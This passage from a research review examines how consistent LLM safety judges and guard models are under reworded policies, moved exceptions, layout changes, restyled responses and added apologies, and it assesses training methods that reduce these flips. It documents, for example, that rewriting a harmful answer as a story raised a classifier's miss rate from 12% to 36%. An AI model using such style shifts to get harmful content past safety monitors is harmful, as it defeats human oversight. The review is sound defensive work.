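Most of the dispute over these results concerns exceptions that were moved to a different place in the policy. Weng and colleagues argue that a policy is a decision rule and that a judge should apply all of it, whatever the order. In their view, moving an exception to the top may make it more prominent but should not change the verdict.

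The objection is that their example also turns a prohibition into a permission. If this caused the flips, most of the flipped verdicts should have changed from unsafe to safe.

In one of their case studies, rewording the policy made the verdict stricter. An agent republished health information from a public website on a blog, and both human labels for the trajectory were "safe". With the original policy, DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged it "safe" in all three runs. When the exception came first, the verdict changed to "unsafe", and the stated reason was that the agent had not verified its authorization to use copyrighted content. A more permissive reading of the policy can't explain this change. Putting authorization first seems to have led the judge to look for a missing authorization, even though the rule concerned private information and the website was public. The synonym rewrite produced the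 same change, so the position of the exception was not the only possible cause.

Another example fits the objection better. An agent refused a clearly illegal request, and DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled the trajectory unsafe every time, but labelled it safe when the exception was moved. "Safe" seems to be the right verdict for a correct refusal, so moving the exception apparently corrected an error, although Weng and colleagues present the change as a failure of measurement.

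Moving exceptions also changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts in the other tests, with excess flip rates of 9.5% in the later repeat, 7.2% under the second policy and 4.1% on ATBench. The effect is therefore probably real for this judge, but it is unclear how much of it is a mistake. Moving the exception without changing its words would separate the effect of position from that of rewording.

Weng and colleagues added administrative notes that shouldn't affect verdicts, such as a version number and a review date, to the policy. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 10.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures include noise, but most of the changes were from safe to unsafe, including all seven for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a very low noise rate. The notes evidently made some judges slightly stricter, and real policies often contain similar ones.

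### The most different prompts and a typical pair

Zhang's range of 24 points compares the two most different prompts out of 12, whereas Weng and colleagues' excess flip rates, mostly below 10%, are averages over rewrites, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

A rough calculation puts them on the same scale. Zhang reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.62 between pairs of prompts. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. Weng and colleagues give the formula that connects it to the flip rate:

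**flip rate = (1 − κ) × (1 − c)**

Here c is the agreement expected by chance. If two prompts each label about 12% of responses harmful, then c = 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.79, and the flip rate is 0.38 × 0.21, or about 8%.

So two of Zhang's prompts typically disagreed on about 8% of responses. Weng and colleagues' judges changed between 4% and 9% of their verdicts before noise was subtracted. These results are consistent, though the similarity may be partly luck because the experiments used different judges, texts and policies. An operator who rewords a prompt once should expect the share of verdicts that change to be closer to 8% than to 24%, and some of those changes will be noise. A researcher who compares published scores could encounter either figure.

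### Changing what the policy permits

Weng and colleagues included a control in which the verdicts should change, because a judge that ignored its policy would pass any test of equivalent rewrites by giving the same verdicts every time. They wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy with the same six rules. Under the strict version, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user has authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient version, sharing is unsafe if the agent has clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm.

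These judges clearly used the policy. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and almost all of the changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. GPT-5.6-sol changed 59% of its verdicts, all in that direction.

For every judge Weng and colleagues tested, the strict-to-lenient switch changed at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

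The control is also fairly easy to pass. The strict policy includes an instruction to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one an instruction to lean towards "safe". A judge could pass by following these general instructions without applying the individual rules.

ASSEBench allows a harder test because human annotators labelled each trajectory under both a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a trajectory clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. If their two policies matched the annotators' standards, a perfect judge that switched from one policy to the other would change its verdict on every ambiguous trajectory and on no clear ones. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

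| Judge | Clear trajectories | Ambiguous trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 50.0 |

The judges changed only slightly more verdicts on the ambiguous trajectories than on the clear ones. They seem to have become more lenient overall instead of identifying the cases where the standard made a difference. Some changes on clear trajectories may be legitimate, because the annotators did not use these exact policies, but a rate of 68% is hard to explain that way.

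Smaller changes in meaning had smaller effects, and sometimes none. The judge DeepSeek-V3.2 responded more to the position of an exception than to the force of a rule. Its excess flip rate was 9.1% for moving an exception and −2.5% for weakening "must not" to "should avoid". The weaker rule may have made no difference to most trajectories, and annotators judged that about 30% of the rewrites intended to change the meaning had not changed it.

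### Stable scores and ignored policies

Some evidence suggests that rewording makes little difference. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored model outputs for harmfulness from 0 to 1 under an original and a reworded system prompt. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.91 for responses alone, 0.67 for responses with the model's reasoning, and 0.58 for the reasoning alone. Hu and colleagues interpret these correlations as consistent behaviour.

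That seems fair for the correlation of 0.91 but generous for the other two. With a correlation of 0.67, the scores from one prompt account for less than half of the variation in the scores from the other. Correlation, like AUROC, is also unaffected by a uniform shift in scores, even one that pushes items across the threshold. Without repeated runs of the same prompt, we can't tell how much of the disagreement was noise.

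Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of stability in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They tested 13 judges, including three guard models, on user requests and chatbot replies in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Rewording the prompt in three ways barely changed most judges' accuracy. The rewordings did not change the definitions of the safety categories, so this result is compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that rewriting the policy itself has an effect. Individual verdicts may still have changed, because accuracy stays the same when as many verdicts become correct as become incorrect.

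More importantly, Alloula and colleagues found that the judges changed too few verdicts when the rules themselves changed. One new policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a listed topic unsafe, so even a request for self-harm support resources counted as unsafe. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow these policies, but on average they changed about 5%, including changes in the wrong direction and noise between repeated runs.

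Removing the policy altogether made almost no difference to accuracy under the original rules, apparently because the judges had learned a similar standard in training. Their stability under rewording may therefore reflect how little they use the policy text rather than a good understanding of it.

Most of the judges could follow unfamiliar rules. When the policy made any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe, most of them labelled over 95% of a set of sports and non-sports texts correctly. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's guard model did much worse. On harmful requests, which this policy counts as safe, the Claude models, NVIDIA's guard and a small model called Tiny Aya still gave the wrong verdict 15% to 45% of the time. Judges seem to err mainly when a policy conflicts with what they have learned to treat as safe or unsafe.

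When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels of categories 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy. Accuracy under the two new policies rose in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 57.5% to 68.1%. In another case, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing.

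The words "safe" and "unsafe" may explain only part of the improvement, because the neutral prompt also had a simpler layout. The original prompt had the judge decide whether a text was of low or high severity and then convert that into a verdict, while the neutral prompt listed which content belonged in which category. Nobody tested the two changes separately.

The small response here also contrasts with the 32% to 71% in Weng and colleagues' control. Unlike their strict and lenient policies, a policy under which support resources are unsafe falls outside ordinary safety standards, and a judge's training probably makes it less likely to follow such a policy. The two studies also used different models, and the policy may have more influence when a judge evaluates an agent's actions than when it evaluates a familiar kind of request.

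### Too sensitive to wording and too insensitive to meaning

These findings seem to pull in opposite directions, but one judge can have both faults. The logit difference d from the earlier sections shows how. A positive d gives the verdict "unsafe", and suppose that training, the policy and its wording each add something to d. Here are two invented items:

| Item | d at first | Change to the prompt | d afterwards | Result |
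|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for self-harm support resources | −4 | A new policy makes it unsafe and adds 2 | −2 | Stays safe, wrongly |
| Paraphrase of a novel | −0.2 | A rewording adds 0.5 | 0.3 | Flips to unsafe, wrongly |

The new policy had four times the effect of the rewording, but it was too weak to overcome the judge's training. The rewording had a small effect on an item already close to the threshold. The copyright category in Zhang's experiment seems to contain many items near the threshold.

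If this account is right, flips from rewording should occur mostly on items near the threshold. Weng and colleagues' results offer only weak support. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an excess flip rate of 4.0% on ambiguous trajectories and 3.3% on clear ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rates were 3.3% and 3.7%. However, "ambiguous" here means that the human label depended on the standard, not that the judge was unsure. The judges also flipped on largely different trajectories. For any two judges, fewer than 20% of the trajectories that flipped for at least one flipped for both. Each judge may have its own borderline cases, and finding them would require its scores as well as its verdicts.

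In the same paper, Weng and colleagues report that 18% to 43% of all flips were unreasonable, meaning that they occurred on a clear trajectory under an equivalent rewrite. The share for GPT-5.6-sol was 31%, which they treat as a remaining weakness even though its excess flip rate was below zero. But they did not subtract noise from this share. About two thirds of the ASSEBench trajectories in that test were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so about 40% of flips would count as unreasonable if they occurred completely at random. A noisy judge with no sensitivity to wording might therefore produce a share of 31%.

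No study has yet properly measured both faults in the same judge. The closest evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.2 reacted more strongly to a moved exception than to a weakened rule. A direct test would have one judge assess the same texts under equivalent rewrites of a policy and under changed policies, with human labels for each policy. It would then count the verdicts that wrongly changed and those that wrongly stayed the same.

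## Changing the layout or style of the judged text

The judged text can change form while the rest of the classifier's prompt stays the same. Two chatbots might give the same dangerous answer, one as a numbered list and the other in paragraphs, and a safety classifier should label both the same way. Researchers have tested changes ranging from adding blank lines to turning the answer into a story. More extensive rewrites make it harder to be sure that only the form has changed.

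### Blank lines, spaces and indentation

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, presents a tool that alters the texts in a benchmark and checks how an LLM judge grades the new versions. Three of its tests make the narrowest changes covered here, altering only the layout. According to the tool's documentation, *Reliability Tests*, one adds blank lines between sentences or paragraphs, another adds extra spaces within sentences, and another indents lines. These changes don't normally affect meaning, although indentation can matter in computer code.

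Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They ran the layout tests on three of their four benchmarks. FORTRESS covers risks to national security and public safety, and HarmBench covers harmful requests more broadly. In both, the judge chooses one of two labels. Persuade consists of essays, which the judge grades on a six-level scale.

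The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, had no layout tests. The tool instead wrote violations into AI agents' transcripts to test whether the judges would detect them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each missed 12.5% of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed 31.3%.

The table shows the four judges' average score on each test. A score appears to be the percentage of texts that received the expected label or grade.

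| Change to the judged text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra blank lines | 72.5 | 61.7 | 35.0 |
| Extra spaces within sentences | 82.5 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| Indented lines | 80.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Longer version | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| Shorter version | 72.5 | not reported | 47.5 |
| Meaning reversed | 50.0 | 63.3 | not reported |
| No change, text repeated | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |

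On HarmBench, all three layout tests scored below every other test, and on Persuade, the test that added extra blank lines scored lowest. On FORTRESS, however, the judges handled every layout change better than a paraphrase. Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do, but that holds for only two of the three benchmarks.

These scores are not flip rates, because the judges scored only 68.2% on HarmBench even when the tool repeated the texts unchanged. Most of the shortfall on the layout tests therefore has nothing to do with layout. A fairer measure is the gap between the scores for a layout test and the repeated text, which was 7 to 18 points on HarmBench and 1 to 11 points on FORTRESS. On Persuade, blank lines lowered the score by 2.5 points, but extra spaces raised it by 15. Extra spaces are unlikely to make a judge better at marking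 essays, so a 15-point difference can probably arise by chance in these tests.

Dev and colleagues also found the judges fairly stable on the two-label safety tasks and much weaker at grading essays. The judges' average scores across all the tests ranged from 60% to 79% on the safety benchmarks and from 37% to 53% on the essays. This comparison favours the safety tasks, because guessing would score about 50% with two labels and about 17% with six equally common grades.

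The size of the grading errors is more informative. The judges' grades were off by an average of 1.3 levels with extra blank lines, 0.7 with indentation and 0.5 with extra spaces, compared with 0.8 when the text was unchanged. Blank lines may have had a real effect, and perhaps a partly legitimate one, because paragraphing is part of how an essay is organized. A safety label, however, should not depend on paragraphing.

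### What ten texts can show

Most of these tests seem to have used only ten texts, since the scores on FORTRESS and Persuade come in steps of ten percentage points. The steps on HarmBench suggest 15 texts.

Such small samples can reveal large differences. On HarmBench texts with extra spaces, Llama 4 Maverick scored 93.3% and the weakest judge scored 40%, which would be 14 and 6 texts out of 15. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, but the gap may reflect the judges' general accuracy rather than how they react to spaces.

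Ten texts are far too few to detect effects of the size Weng and colleagues measured when they reworded policies. If extra spaces flipped 5% of a judge's verdicts, a test on ten texts would show no flips about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

A perfect score on a few items is also weak evidence. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracies and found that the standard formula makes error bars too narrow. If a model gets ten out of ten, the formula gives error bars of zero width. Even with 100 items, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. The 95% Wilson interval is 72% to 100% for a score of ten out of ten, and 49% to 94% for eight out of ten.

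Averaging over four judges gives 40 verdicts on ten texts, but this helps less than it seems to because all four judges may get the same unusually hard text wrong. The 18-point gap for indentation on HarmBench is the most likely to be a real effect of layout, but it is based on about 15 texts. The abstract of *Judge Reliability Harness* describes the experiments as preliminary, which seems right. The tool is public, so anyone can repeat the tests with more texts.

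### Bullet points, news reports and stories

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of whole responses and used a larger sample. They took 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark where three people had labelled each response. They then had Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rewrite each response three times, as a bulleted list, in a formal news tone and as a story. They instructed it to change only the style and keep the same keywords and information.

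Eiras and colleagues also had the new versions labelled by hand, with the original labels hidden. The new labels matched the old ones for all the lists and stories and 99% of the news versions.

The study tested four guard models: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and HarmBench's fine-tuned Llama 2 classifier. For each model, the tables show the percentage of unsafe responses it labelled safe, followed by the percentage of safe responses it labelled unsafe.

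| False negative rate | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

| False positive rate | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
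| Llama Guard 3 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| WildGuard | 12 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

The HarmBench classifier changed the most. When the responses were turned into stories, its false negative rate rose from 12% to 36%, or from six missed responses to 18. The evidence for an effect is weakest if the classifier caught all six responses it had originally missed and missed 18 others. Even then, chance would produce such an uneven split only about 2% of the time, so the effect is probably real.

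The evidence for the other models is weaker. ShieldGemma missed ten more stories than originals, but the tables don't show how many verdicts changed in the opposite direction. WildGuard missed six stories and one original, a difference that could just about be chance. (Its miss rate rose by 0.10, to 0.12. Eiras and colleagues' text mistakenly gives 0.12 as the increase.) Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer story than originals and wrongly flagged three more, which is too little to show an effect.

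Bullet points improved every model's accuracy, but only by one or two extra correct verdicts out of 100. That gain is too small to justify reformatting responses as lists.

Eiras and colleagues left out error bars because they ran the models at temperature zero, but testing only 50 responses of each kind still leaves uncertainty.

Together, the two error rates show that three of the four models became more lenient with stories, while Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter if it changed at all. Out of 100 responses, the HarmBench classifier flagged 55 originals but 39 stories. ShieldGemma's count fell from 30 to 17 and WildGuard's from 55 to 47, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 54 to 58. A lower threshold might catch some of the missed stories, but with more false alarms.

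The rise in WildGuard's false negative rate barely shows in its accuracy, which fell only from 93% to 91%.

### Is a story still the same answer?

Rewriting a response as a story changes much more than its white space. In Eiras and colleagues' example, the original response names two general methods for infiltrating a government agency. The story keeps both methods but adds wolves, shadows and a whispering stranger. A guard model could reasonably treat fiction more leniently than instructions, and some policies permit fiction that describes crimes.

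The human labels are a good answer to this objection, since annotators who couldn't see the original labels gave every story the same label as its original. But a binary label doesn't measure how harmful a response is, so a story could be less useful to a criminal than the original and still count as unsafe. If a guard model's standard is slightly more lenient than the annotators', a small drop in harmfulness could change its verdict even if the model isn't sensitive to style.

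This could explain a few of the flips, but probably not a tripling of the false negative rate. Llama Guard 3 missed only one of the 50 unsafe stories, so the harmful content must still have been recognizable. Stories are also an extreme case, and Pinneri and Louizos found that guard models' verdicts can flip on an ordinary paraphrase.

### Apologies and wordy answers

Chatbots often apologize when they refuse a request, so a judge might learn to associate apologies with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 general models as judges. They started with 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. After seeing two worked examples, the judge picked the safer answer in each pair or called a tie.

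In one test, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy that either began with an apology or said the same thing in more words. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant counted a tie as the correct verdict and measured the net preference, which is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage the original won. A value of 100 means the judge always chose the altered copy, and zero means it called ties or split its choices evenly.

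The other test is closer to how researchers compare chatbots. Each pair contained answers from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant altered all the answers from one model and measured how many points that model's win rate rose or fell. In both tests they averaged over the two orders of the answers. The last column of the table shows how many verdicts changed when a judge repeated the same task.

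| Judge | Apology, same answer | Wordy, same answer | Apology, win rate | Wordy, win rate | Repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −25 | 15 | −1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | −14 | 13 | −1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | −9 | 12 | −1 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −12 | 10 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | −5 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
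| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | −22 | 5 | −2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | −5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Command R | −49 | 8 | −8 | −1 | 1.6 |

Nine of the 11 judges strongly preferred the apologetic copy, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. Command R leaned toward the other copy, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral. The effect on win rates was much smaller, at up to 15 points, but still far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which never exceeded 0.6 points.

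Wordiness mattered much less. Most judges slightly preferred the shorter of two answers that were otherwise the same, and no win rate moved by more than two points. Command R preferred the wordy versions, but it also wrote them, so it may prefer its own style. The researchers checked only informally that the wordy versions kept the original meaning.

The apology result is an imperfect measure of sensitivity to style because, in the printed example, the added sentence also claims that the chatbot can't respond to the request. The harmful answer follows anyway, so the addition doesn't obviously make the response safer. But a judge forced to choose between two otherwise identical answers might defensibly pick the one that expresses reluctance. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant don't report what human annotators thought of the altered pairs.

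The win-rate test also exaggerates the effect in practice, because it added an apology to every answer from one model. If one chatbot's apology rate were 20 percentage points higher than a rival's, and the effect were proportional, GPT-4 Turbo's 15-point shift would shrink to about three points. That could still change the order of two closely matched chatbots.

Agreement with human annotators was a poor guide to robustness. Llama 3 70B agreed with them most often, in 71% of cases, but had a strong preference for apologies. Command R Plus was the least affected by apologies but had the joint-lowest agreement rate, 62%. The agreement rates may understate how well the judges assess safety, because annotators could choose the better-written answer when two were equally safe, while the judges were told to call a tie.

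Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Win rates shifted less with Llama 3 70B as the judge than with the 8B version, but they shifted about as much with GPT-4o as with GPT-4o mini. A panel of three judges with partly opposing biases reduced the effects but remained somewhat sensitive to apologies and to the order of the answers.

### Choosing between two answers and labelling one

A filter labels one text at a time, and its verdict changes only if the text's score crosses a threshold. A judge that compares two texts has no fixed threshold, so a tiny difference between them can decide the result. A net preference of 97 therefore does not mean that an apology would flip 97% of a filter's verdicts.

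The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a dangerous answer has a logit difference d of 4, and adding an apology lowers it to 3.7. The score falls from 0.982 to 0.976, and the label stays "unsafe". But if the judge has to choose the safer of the two versions, it picks the apologetic one because its d is lower. If every answer in a test behaved this way, the apology would win every comparison without changing any labels.

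This is a simplification, because a judge that receives both answers at once can call a tie when they are nearly identical, without scoring each one separately. Judges seem to do this rarely. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open models pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well but differed in style. When the models compared the responses directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the two scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases.

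Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of ordinary chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two directly, but in only 9% when it scored each answer separately.

Yagubyan found a similar mismatch with two small OpenAI models. When the models scored pairs of good answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet the same judges often picked a consistent winner when they compared the answers directly. Direct comparisons also require choosing an order for the answers, which single labels do not. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment, answer order shifted Claude 3 Haiku's win rates by 29 points, more than any apology did.

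Neither Tripathi and colleagues nor Yagubyan tested safety verdicts, and style may affect those differently. For example, wordiness often helped a response win in Tripathi and colleagues' comparisons, but it counted slightly against a response with most of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety judges. Scores given to each text separately are also coarse, and safe-or-unsafe labels are coarser still, so a small shift in a judge's assessment may not change either.

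Individual safety labels can still change when the same text is presented differently, as they did with the stories. *Style Over Substance* found that adding text around unchanged replies shifted some judges' results by much more than they vary between repeated runs. For other judges, including one deployed guard model, the shift was within that normal variation.

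## Making verdicts depend less on form

Pinneri and Louizos introduce a training method that makes guard models less sensitive to wording. They illustrate the problem with two refusals. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe at a threshold of 0.5. These scores are probabilities of "safe", unlike the p(unsafe) scores in the earlier sections.

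The two sentences don't mean exactly the same thing, and the word "unsafe", which is also one of the labels, may have caused part of the drop. But results for 19 hand-written refusals suggest a wider problem, with failures that seem to be rare but extreme. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each refusal an average score above 0.95 across many user prompts, but for 14 of the 19, the score differed from that of a standard refusal by more than 0.5 on at least one prompt.

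### How often a rewording flips the verdict

For the main test, Pinneri and Louizos took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small general model, wrote the responses, reworded each one several times, and judged which rewordings kept the meaning. The table shows the percentage of responses for which at least one rewording flipped the verdict. "Confidently unsafe" means an original score of at most 0.25, and "confidently safe" means at least 0.75.

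| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | In between | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Safe verdicts were very stable, but unsafe ones were not. This is worse for a filter than the reverse, because the filter may block a harmful reply in one wording and let it through in another.

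However, this measure makes the problem look larger than testing a single rewording would, because a set counts as flipped if even one rewording changes the verdict. If each of ten rewordings had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, about 40% of sets would count as flipped (1 − 0.95^10).

### Training towards a shared target

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to score all the rewordings of a response alike:

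1. **Paraphrase set.** Collect the rewordings that passed the meaning check, and have the guard model score each one.
2. **Shared target.** Calculate one score, t, that every member of the set should get.
3. **Loss.** Measure the average distance between the n scores and the target, and adjust the model to reduce it:

**loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n**

They used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. The method needs no human labels, since the target comes from the model's own scores.

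The choice of training target can change which verdict the model learns. Suppose five wordings of a hateful reply get safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.55, so training towards the mean would teach the model to classify all five as safe, although it originally rated three of them unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target by checking whether the scores have a long tail on one side. In this example:

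- The scores become logits of −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 2.20 and 2.94.
- The lower quartile, median and upper quartile are −0.85, −0.41 and 2.20.
- Bowley's skewness, a measure based on quartiles, is (2.20 − 0.85 + 2 × 0.41) / (2.20 + 0.85) = 0.71.
- A clearly positive value means that a few wordings look much safer than the rest, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.30.
- The loss before training is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.65) / 5 = 0.29.

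The target is the 75th percentile if the tail is on the unsafe side, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.

Scores drifted towards safe when the mean was the target, probably because averaging raised many unsafe scores and lowered few safe ones. Judging by the flip rates, replies that scored unsafe often had a rewording that scored safe, while the reverse was rare. Some models no longer rated any reply confidently unsafe. These models flipped less, but that alone doesn't show improvement, since a model that rated every reply safe would never flip. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell by about 1%. Using the median did no better, so outliers can't be the whole explanation.

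*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme version of this problem, in which a model trained only for consistency learned to answer "Yes" to every question. The remedy was to add a second loss term that rewards correct answers, which requires labels.

The target that Pinneri and Louizos call conservative is not always so. If five wordings of a harmful reply get scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, the two low scores form a tail on the unsafe side, and the target is 0.80, well above the mean of 0.50. The model had caught two of the five wordings, but training pushes it to miss all of them. Because the method uses no labels, it can only follow the majority of the model's own scores.

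### What the training achieved

Pinneri and Louizos report that training reduced variability across paraphrases by about 58% and improved accuracy by about 2.5%. The 58% is the average relative fall in a flip rate that weights the three confidence groups equally, regardless of how many replies each contains. The accuracy gain is also relative and is about 1.6 percentage points in absolute terms.

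An appendix to the paper instead divides the replies at the 0.5 threshold, and the result looks more modest. The table shows separate flip rates for replies originally scored unsafe and safe, then accuracy on BeaverTails, all in percent.

| Guard model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Safe, before | Safe, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
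| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5 | 36.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7 | 65.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4 | 46.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4 | 35.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 47.7 | 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6 | 33.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 48.0 | 49.1 |

Flips among replies scored unsafe fell by about a third on average. Flips among replies scored safe rose in five of the six models, and safe replies were probably far more numerous. For Llama Guard 3 8B, a flip rate of 0.25% among confidently safe replies implies at least about 400 such replies, while the 59.1% rate among unsafe replies is consistent with 13 out of 22. If the two groups stayed the same size and more than about 90% of replies were initially scored safe, this model's total number of flipped sets rose.

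The training still seems worthwhile for an operator who mainly worries about harmful replies getting through. Accuracy rose in five of the six models, which would be unlikely if the training had merely made them more lenient. Calibration also improved, except in the two Granite Guardian models. But ShieldGemma was still right less than half the time on this benchmark, so making it more consistent is of little use.

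Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that were not in the training data, including legalese and pirate talk. Flip rates fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Three of the four increases were among confidently safe replies, where the rate for Granite Guardian 8B rose from 19% to 27%. Training seems to have reduced sensitivity to styles beyond those in the training paraphrases, but not eliminated it.

### Paraphrases that change the meaning

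The method depends on the paraphrases being equivalent, and the small model that wrote them also checked them. Pinneri and Louizos tested this checker on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At its basic setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated at least 4 out of 5. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but the checker then found fewer than 7% of the truly similar pairs.

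Some of the printed examples look doubtful. One pairs "Don't let anyone in." with "Prevent any unauthorized access.", but only the second permits authorized visitors. Llama Guard 3 originally scored them 0.21 and 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44. This narrowed the gap but probably made the verdict on the second sentence worse, because the model now labels an ordinary security instruction unsafe.

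Training worked well on another example, a reply recommending that people with mental disabilities be kept apart from society. The reply scored 0.26 in one wording and 0.87 in a politer one that described this as being for their own protection. After training, the scores fell to 0.09 and 0.25. The method should fix this kind of failure, where polite wording hides the same proposal.

### Which methods hold up when the data changes

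*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making general-purpose models less sensitive to prompt format. It tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, a few of which involve detecting harassment or racial stereotypes. The formats varied in separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples.

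Batch calibration did best at first, raising average accuracy on all eight models and significantly narrowing the gap between the best and worst of ten formats on six of them. It subtracts each label's average log-probability over a batch of inputs. With two labels, this is the same as taking the difference d between their logits for each item and subtracting the batch's average d. If a new separator adds 0.5 to every d, the average also rises by 0.5 and the change cancels out.

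Batch calibration has a weakness: it tends to split any batch into similar numbers of each label. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one class 90% of the data, its average rank among the methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the ordinary prompt at 2.7. Moderation traffic is usually at least that lopsided. If most messages are harmless and the average d is −4, subtracting that average moves a harmless message from −3 to +1, and it gets blocked. An operator could avoid this by running one fixed set of texts through the old and new formats and subtracting only the difference between the two averages.

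Fine-tuning with LoRA on varied formats gave the highest accuracy but significantly narrowed the gap between formats on only one of the eight models. When the training data came from a different source, accuracy fell below the baseline. Adding a consistency loss lowered accuracy and widened the gap compared with training on varied formats alone. Another method, which penalizes answers that change when random tokens replace some of the input, ranked last overall.

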